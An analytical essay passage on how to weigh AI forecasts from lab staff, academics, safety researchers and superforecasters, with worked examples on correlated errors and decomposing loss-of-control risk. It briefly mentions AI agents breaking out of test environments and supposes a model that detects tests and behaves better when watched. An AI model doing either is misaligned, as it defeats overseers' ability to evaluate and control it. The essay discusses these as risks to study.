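The existing anonymous answers can't show whether frontier-lab staff say different things when they are named. AI Impacts anonymises its results but doesn't identify which respondents work at frontier labs. *Pacing the Frontier* has both named and anonymous signatories, but they all endorsed the same text. A lab could test for an effect of anonymity by asking a random half of its staff to answer under their own names and the rest to answer anonymously. A difference would show that people adjust what they say, but not whether they do it to please investors, managers or friends.

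The evidence on whether owning shares affects people's views is mostly individual cases, such as Coxon leaving before his Anthropic shares vested. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't compare respondents with and without shares. A simple comparison could also mislead. Early employees usually have the most valuable shares, and they joined when few people believed in the company, so they may be the strongest believers for reasons unrelated to money. It would be fairer to compare people who joined at the same time, or to ask the same people before and after they sell.

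An Anthropic plan could separate the effect of exposure to internal data from the other explanations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would see the internal data without working for the company or, presumably, owning its shares. If they recorded their forecasts before they arrived and again a few months later, a shift towards the staff's views would be good evidence that the internal data are persuasive. Some of the shift could still come from sharing an office with the staff, so the best comparison would be with evaluators who studied the same data elsewhere.

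## Whether any group deserves more weight

Nobody has run the studies that could show how much of the disagreement comes from inside knowledge, but governments, investors and journalists still have to decide whose forecasts to use. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed tests for choosing between experts. By those tests, different groups deserve more weight on different questions about AI.

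### How an outsider can judge experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how someone with no training in a subject can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

An outsider can't easily judge experts' arguments directly, because they rest on claims that only specialists can check. Goldman suggests watching how two experts respond to each other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, the first probably knows more. This is only a rough guide, since a practised debater can give the same impression.

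Credentials depend on agreement with whoever awards them. NeurIPS reviewers who accept a paper think its authors are competent at machine learning, but they don't assess whether those authors can forecast the arrival of AGI.

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Of the studies funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies' researchers needn't have lied, since a company may prefer to fund studies of drugs it expects to do well. A bias is harder to spot when a whole field shares it, because the colleagues an outsider would ask for a second opinion have it too.

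Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Only an astronomer can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and check. Similarly, a layperson who couldn't forecast a benchmark score can check an expert's forecast once the score is published.

A good record on one task may not carry over to another. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that experience produces reliable judgement only when the signs an expert can see are regularly connected to what happens next, and the expert has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting people's errors and Klein had studied the skill of firefighters.

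A neonatal nurse can learn to recognise an infection before the blood test comes back, because sick babies show early signs and the nurse soon finds out which babies were ill. Someone who picks shares also gets quick feedback but has few reliable patterns to learn, because the market price already reflects any useful public information.

Kahneman and Klein also found that people are often good at one part of their job and poor at another, and that they struggle to notice where their skill ends. Auditors, for example, can be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less so on signs of fraud. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure when their evidence fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive.

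Their analysis covers intuitive judgements. Some AI forecasts come from explicit calculations, but most estimates of when AGI will arrive or whether it will be dangerous still require intuition in at least one step.

### The case for and against each group

#### Frontier-lab staff

People at frontier labs can claim to have seen evidence that others haven't. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, made an early version of this case a few months after leaving OpenAI. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming. By his account, they had been called crazy but had "trusted the trendlines" and correctly predicted the advances of the previous few years. He left open whether they would be right about the next few.

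Some of his own forecasts have done well. He expected machines to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and they have for much of the work people do on a computer. It is too early to judge his claim that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

Aschenbrenner's essay is weak evidence for the value of secrets, though. He says in a closing note that it draws only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or San Francisco gossip. His central calculation is also simple. He estimated that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, together equivalent to a tenfold annual increase in computing power. An academic could have made the same calculation from public data, so his success is a reason to give more weight to people who took the trends seriously, wherever they worked.

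Leopold Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject. He had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time his essay came out, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He may have founded it because he already believed the forecast, but an outsider can't easily tell.

Lab staff have a better claim to extra weight because they regularly predict how a training run will turn out and learn the answer within weeks or months. That is close to the feedback Kahneman and Klein require for trusting expert intuition. That experience should make them good at predicting the next model. It gives them much less practice at predicting how a society will respond to AI, or how a system far beyond today's would behave.

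#### Academics

The best argument for giving academics extra weight is that they are more independent. Most don't own shares in a frontier lab or report to one, and their profession trains them to look for flaws. Goldman gives more weight to a supporter who has tried to refute an argument and failed than to one who simply accepted it. If a sceptical professor studies a lab's claims and comes to agree with them, that agreement is therefore better evidence than one more employee's.

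But academics see less of the newest systems. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that academics seemed less "clued in" than many politicians and members of the public. That is a rival's opinion, and many academics follow new models closely. Scepticism can also become a habit, which is a more serious problem. Someone who dismissed every bold prediction about AI between 1960 and 2010 would usually have been right, even if they knew nothing that would help them recognise a correct one.

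#### Safety researchers

Safety researchers have spent the most time on the question of whether people will lose control of AI. Goldman distinguishes a field's main questions from questions about the evidence and arguments that bear on them. Someone can know every argument about loss of control and still be wrong about whether it will happen. Safety researchers are clearly experts on the arguments, whereas most of the other researchers in Field's 2025 survey knew little more than the names of basic safety concepts such as scalable oversight.

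The usual objection to giving safety researchers more weight is that they were worried about AI before they entered the field, and that their colleagues and funders mostly share the worry. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They would not defer at all to the safety community's views on AI safety.

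Safety researchers' concern about AI when they entered the field is a good reason to discount their probability estimates, but not to ignore their arguments, because how people came to a belief doesn't show whether their arguments for it are sound. Safety researchers also aren't simply repeating what they heard when they joined. In the 2020 survey of 75 safety and governance researchers, most had become less convinced by the field's best-known scenario since entering it.

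#### Superforecasters

Superforecasters have records that anyone can check, and most have no career or shares that depend on AI. Researchers have also long doubted specialists' forecasts. Armstrong (1981) drew on dozens of studies to argue in *How Expert Are the Experts?* that expertise beyond a minimal level does little to improve predictions. Kahneman and Klein cite a later study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts.

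Tetlock's result is a weaker reason to favor superforecasters than it might seem. Kahneman and Klein conclude from it that long-range political forecasting is impossible, which would apply to superforecasters too. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved fairly quickly, and they have had no feedback on events without precedent. In 2022 they underestimated AI progress by more than the specialists did, and they have since raised their estimates of its impact by more, but this shows only that they respond to evidence about capabilities, and there has been little comparable evidence about extinction.

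### Why a thousand opinions can count as three

Goldman uses probability theory to show that the number of people on each side of a dispute between groups is weak evidence of who is right if people on one side are repeating each other. Suppose Marta, the invented lab researcher, says that AI will soon run experiments without help, and a colleague agrees. The colleague's agreement should make a listener more confident only if the colleague is more likely to agree with Marta when she is right than when she is wrong.

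If the colleague agrees with Marta 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong, the agreement adds no evidence. If the colleague agrees 80% of the time when she is right and 40% when she is wrong, the agreement doubles the odds that she is right. A listener who thought her claim 50% likely after hearing it from her would now think it 67% likely.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception to the principle is a colleague who always copies Marta, but chose her because she had been right more often than anyone else in the office. The copying then gives a listener who doesn't know Marta's record evidence that she is reliable.

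Most researchers are neither completely independent nor mere copies of each other. A standard formula in statistics covers the cases in between. If *n* people make forecasts, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the average of their forecasts is as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate, meaning their errors have the same variance, and that the average weights their forecasts equally.

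We can treat each person's error as the sum of two parts. One part is shared, perhaps because everyone has read the same misleading paper, and the other is the person's own. The fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared part is *r*. The individual parts tend to cancel out as more people join, but the shared part stays the same size.

| People | Average correlation (invented) | Equivalent number of independent people |
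|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | About 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | About 3 |
| 50 | 0.05 | About 14 |
| 50 | 0.3 | About 3 |

If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, surveying 1,000 people is hardly better than surveying 50. Surveying 50 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 would be much more informative than either. To match that group, the 1,000 people would need individual errors a little under half as large.

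Shared errors can also make a survey look far more precise than it is. Suppose individual forecasts of when AGI will arrive have errors with a standard deviation of ten years. The average of 1,000 forecasts would have a margin of error of about seven months if those errors were independent, but about 11 years if they had a correlation of 0.3 with one another.

The survey's results wouldn't reveal an error that respondents share, because it would move everyone's answer in the same direction. Measuring how much of a group's error is shared would take many forecasts whose outcomes are already known, and nobody has published such a measurement for lab staff, academics or safety researchers. There is reason to suspect the shared portion is fairly high in all three groups, because colleagues at a lab watch the same training runs, safety researchers read the same essays, and nearly everyone looks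 at the same charts of the length of tasks AI can complete.

Agreement alone isn't a sign of shared error. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because they are all right.

### Whether extinction estimates should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the search for the group with the best estimates, at least for the risk of extinction. They argue that nobody's estimate of that risk is reliable enough to justify government policy, because there are only three ways to support an estimate and none of them works for extinction.

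The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of a species losing control of machines it built. Another is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can work out how often large asteroids should hit the Earth from how often small ones do, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

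Narayanan and Kapoor use the 2022 tournament as an example. A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the participants' written reasons were much like ordinary people's speculation.

#### Why records don't settle it

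Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record can't show who is right about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1%, so he reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. They calculate that Brier scores would need about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. Another common scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would still need about a hundred million.

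Much of that number comes from the example's setup, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only about one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough under either rule. That is still nearly six times as many as the whole tournament had. Skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures also might not carry over to AI.

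Combining many people's estimates doesn't remove a bias they share, and Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the likely biases exaggerate the risk. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that other biases might lower the estimates, but they find the arguments for these less persuasive. They also consider these biases less relevant, because people use high estimates to justify restrictions.

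#### Replies

One reader replied to the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies would raise it. They want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether the same should hold if the risk is high.

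Giving up numbers wouldn't remove the guesswork. An official who calls the risk "remote" has still made an estimate, and nobody can tell whether "remote" means 1% or one in a million. But numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, puzzled experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

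A government may also need only a rough figure. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1%, so it passes on the AI specialists' median of 3% but not on the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the rule cost $100 million, the threshold would be 0.1% and it would pass on either estimate. The choice of experts matters only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

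This answers only part of the objection. The claim that the rule would reduce the danger by a tenth is as hard to justify as the probability itself. And if people value survival more than any finite sum, the threshold falls almost to zero and nearly any restriction seems worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God.

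Their essay gives good reason not to treat 3%, 5% or 25% as a measurement, but weaker reason to treat every number as equally plausible, and they don't quite do that themselves. They write that if anyone's figures deserve attention, it should be the forecasting experts', because past research found that such forecasters outperform specialists. They also accept forecasts of clearly defined AI milestones, where a good track record is evidence of future accuracy.

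### How the ranking changes with the question

The table gives one reasonable ranking, based on access to evidence, feedback and interests. No study has tested it directly.

| Question | Feedback on earlier forecasts | Group with the best claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will models do next year? | Within months | Lab staff | No published accuracy scores |
| When will AI research be automated? | Within months for single tasks, none yet for the whole job | Superforecasters who have seen lab data | Earlier forecasts were too slow |
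| Will advanced AI escape human control? | Only from tests and small incidents | Safety researchers, for their arguments | Many chose the field because they were worried |

#### What models will do next year

Forecasting benchmark scores comes closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because scores often follow regular trends and forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Lab staff also know what their company is training and what it plans to publish. Epoch AI found that knowing these publication plans would have helped in the survey of forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low, partly because many people expected labs to avoid reporting high scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

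Expertise was uneven even here, since the same forecasters predicted mathematics scores well and company revenue badly. A few people were also careless and forecast scores on a machine learning test above its theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

Outsiders can be nearly as well informed as lab staff on this question, because labs release most of their advances within months. An academic who follows every release probably deserves more weight than a lab employee who works on payroll software.

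#### When AI research is automated

Forecasters get good feedback on predictions about how much code AI will write or how long a task it can finish, but none yet on when a lab will run without human researchers, because nobody has seen that happen. Lab staff are still the best source on the current state of AI. Their predictions of when labs will no longer need human researchers deserve more caution, because that forecast matters most to their investors.

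Superforecasters have less at stake and are used to combining trends with reasons for delay. They would forecast best with access to the labs' data, which they usually don't have, and help from academics who understand why choosing a research idea might be harder to automate than testing one.

In 22 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, participants discussed milestones or evidence that would considerably change their minds. Progress in coding came up in eight. One professor's example was a system that could write 10,000 correct lines of code. Another participant would look for AI that made researchers ten times as productive. These answers offer another way to judge people on this question, because interviewers could go back when the evidence arrived and ask whether they had changed their forecasts. Outsiders would have good reason to put less trust in someone who named a test in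 advance and then ignored the result.

#### Whether advanced AI escapes human control

AI agents have already broken out of test environments, so forecasters can practise predicting loss of control on a small scale, such as by estimating how many of these incidents will happen next year. A permanent loss of control would be different because the systems involved would be far more capable, and people might get no chance to learn from the first mistake.

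Feedback can even mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected them. Safety tests carry a milder version of this danger. If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, each test it passes makes its developers more confident without making the model any safer.

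Lab staff can observe today's models more closely than anyone else, which gives them useful evidence about what training does. But nobody has experience with a system that could outwit its developers, so lab staff have much less of an advantage in judging the risk from one. For the same reason, superforecasters can't rely on their track records. Safety researchers, along with critics who have studied the relevant arguments and still reject them, have the best claim to know those arguments. None of this, however, makes a safety researcher's risk estimate of 25% more reliable than an academic's estimate of 5%.

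### Equal weights, past records or the arguments themselves

#### Equal weights

The simplest way to combine the groups' estimates is to weight them equally. Suppose academics put the chance of losing control of AI at 5%, lab staff at 10%, safety researchers at 25% and superforecasters at 1%. The average of these invented figures is about 10%, and the median is 7.5%.

Giving each group equal weight protects against favouring the wrong one. Armstrong's doubts about the value of expertise support this approach, as does the 2022 tournament, where combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group would have. But the average depends on the choice of groups. If safety researchers at labs and safety researchers at nonprofits count as two groups and both estimate 25%, the average rises to about 13% without any new evidence.

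#### Weighting by record

Where forecasts can be checked against results, it makes sense to give more weight to the group that has been more accurate. Suppose one group's forecasts of benchmark scores have typically been off by 5 points and another's by 10. If their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives 80% of the weight to the first group. If the first group now predicts a score of 70% and the second predicts 50%, the combined forecast is 66%.

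The less accurate group deserves less weight if the groups make similar mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best combination would give that group no weight, because its forecasts would add nothing to the better group's. If the correlation were lower, even a fairly inaccurate group would be worth including.

A short forecasting record can easily mislead. If two equally skilled groups each answered ten unrelated questions, chance alone could give either group anywhere from about 21% to 79% of the weight. Experts have made few clearly defined AI forecasts that have already come due, and many of those depend on the same surprise about language models.

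It may be better to give more weight to particular individuals than to any profession. Among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. Seeing two familiar names near the top is some evidence of lasting skill, though luck also affects a single year's results.

#### Judging the arguments

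Records are of little use on the question of control, so a reader who wants more than an average has to look at the arguments. But *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that training gives experts a significant advantage, so an outsider who tries to settle the issue alone is unlikely to succeed. Thomas Dietterich, the AI researcher who declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that instead of asking researchers for guesses, funders should pay for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Such research could give outsiders more evidence to work with.

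Breaking an estimate into steps can show where two experts disagree. Suppose both agree that losing control would require three things: an AI with harmful goals, tests that fail to reveal them, and people who can't stop the system once it acts. Each expert would then estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Safety researcher | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
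| The AI has harmful goals | 80% | 50% |
| Tests fail to reveal them | 70% | 40% |
| People can't stop it | 50% | 5% |
| All three | 28% | 1% |

Their totals differ by a factor of 28, but their estimates for each of the first two steps are within a factor of two of each other. Most of the disagreement is about whether people could stop the system. Real researchers in Field's survey were similarly divided over whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Some of the most relevant experts on stopping a system may be the people who run data centres and defend computer networks. None of the surveys treats them as a separate group.
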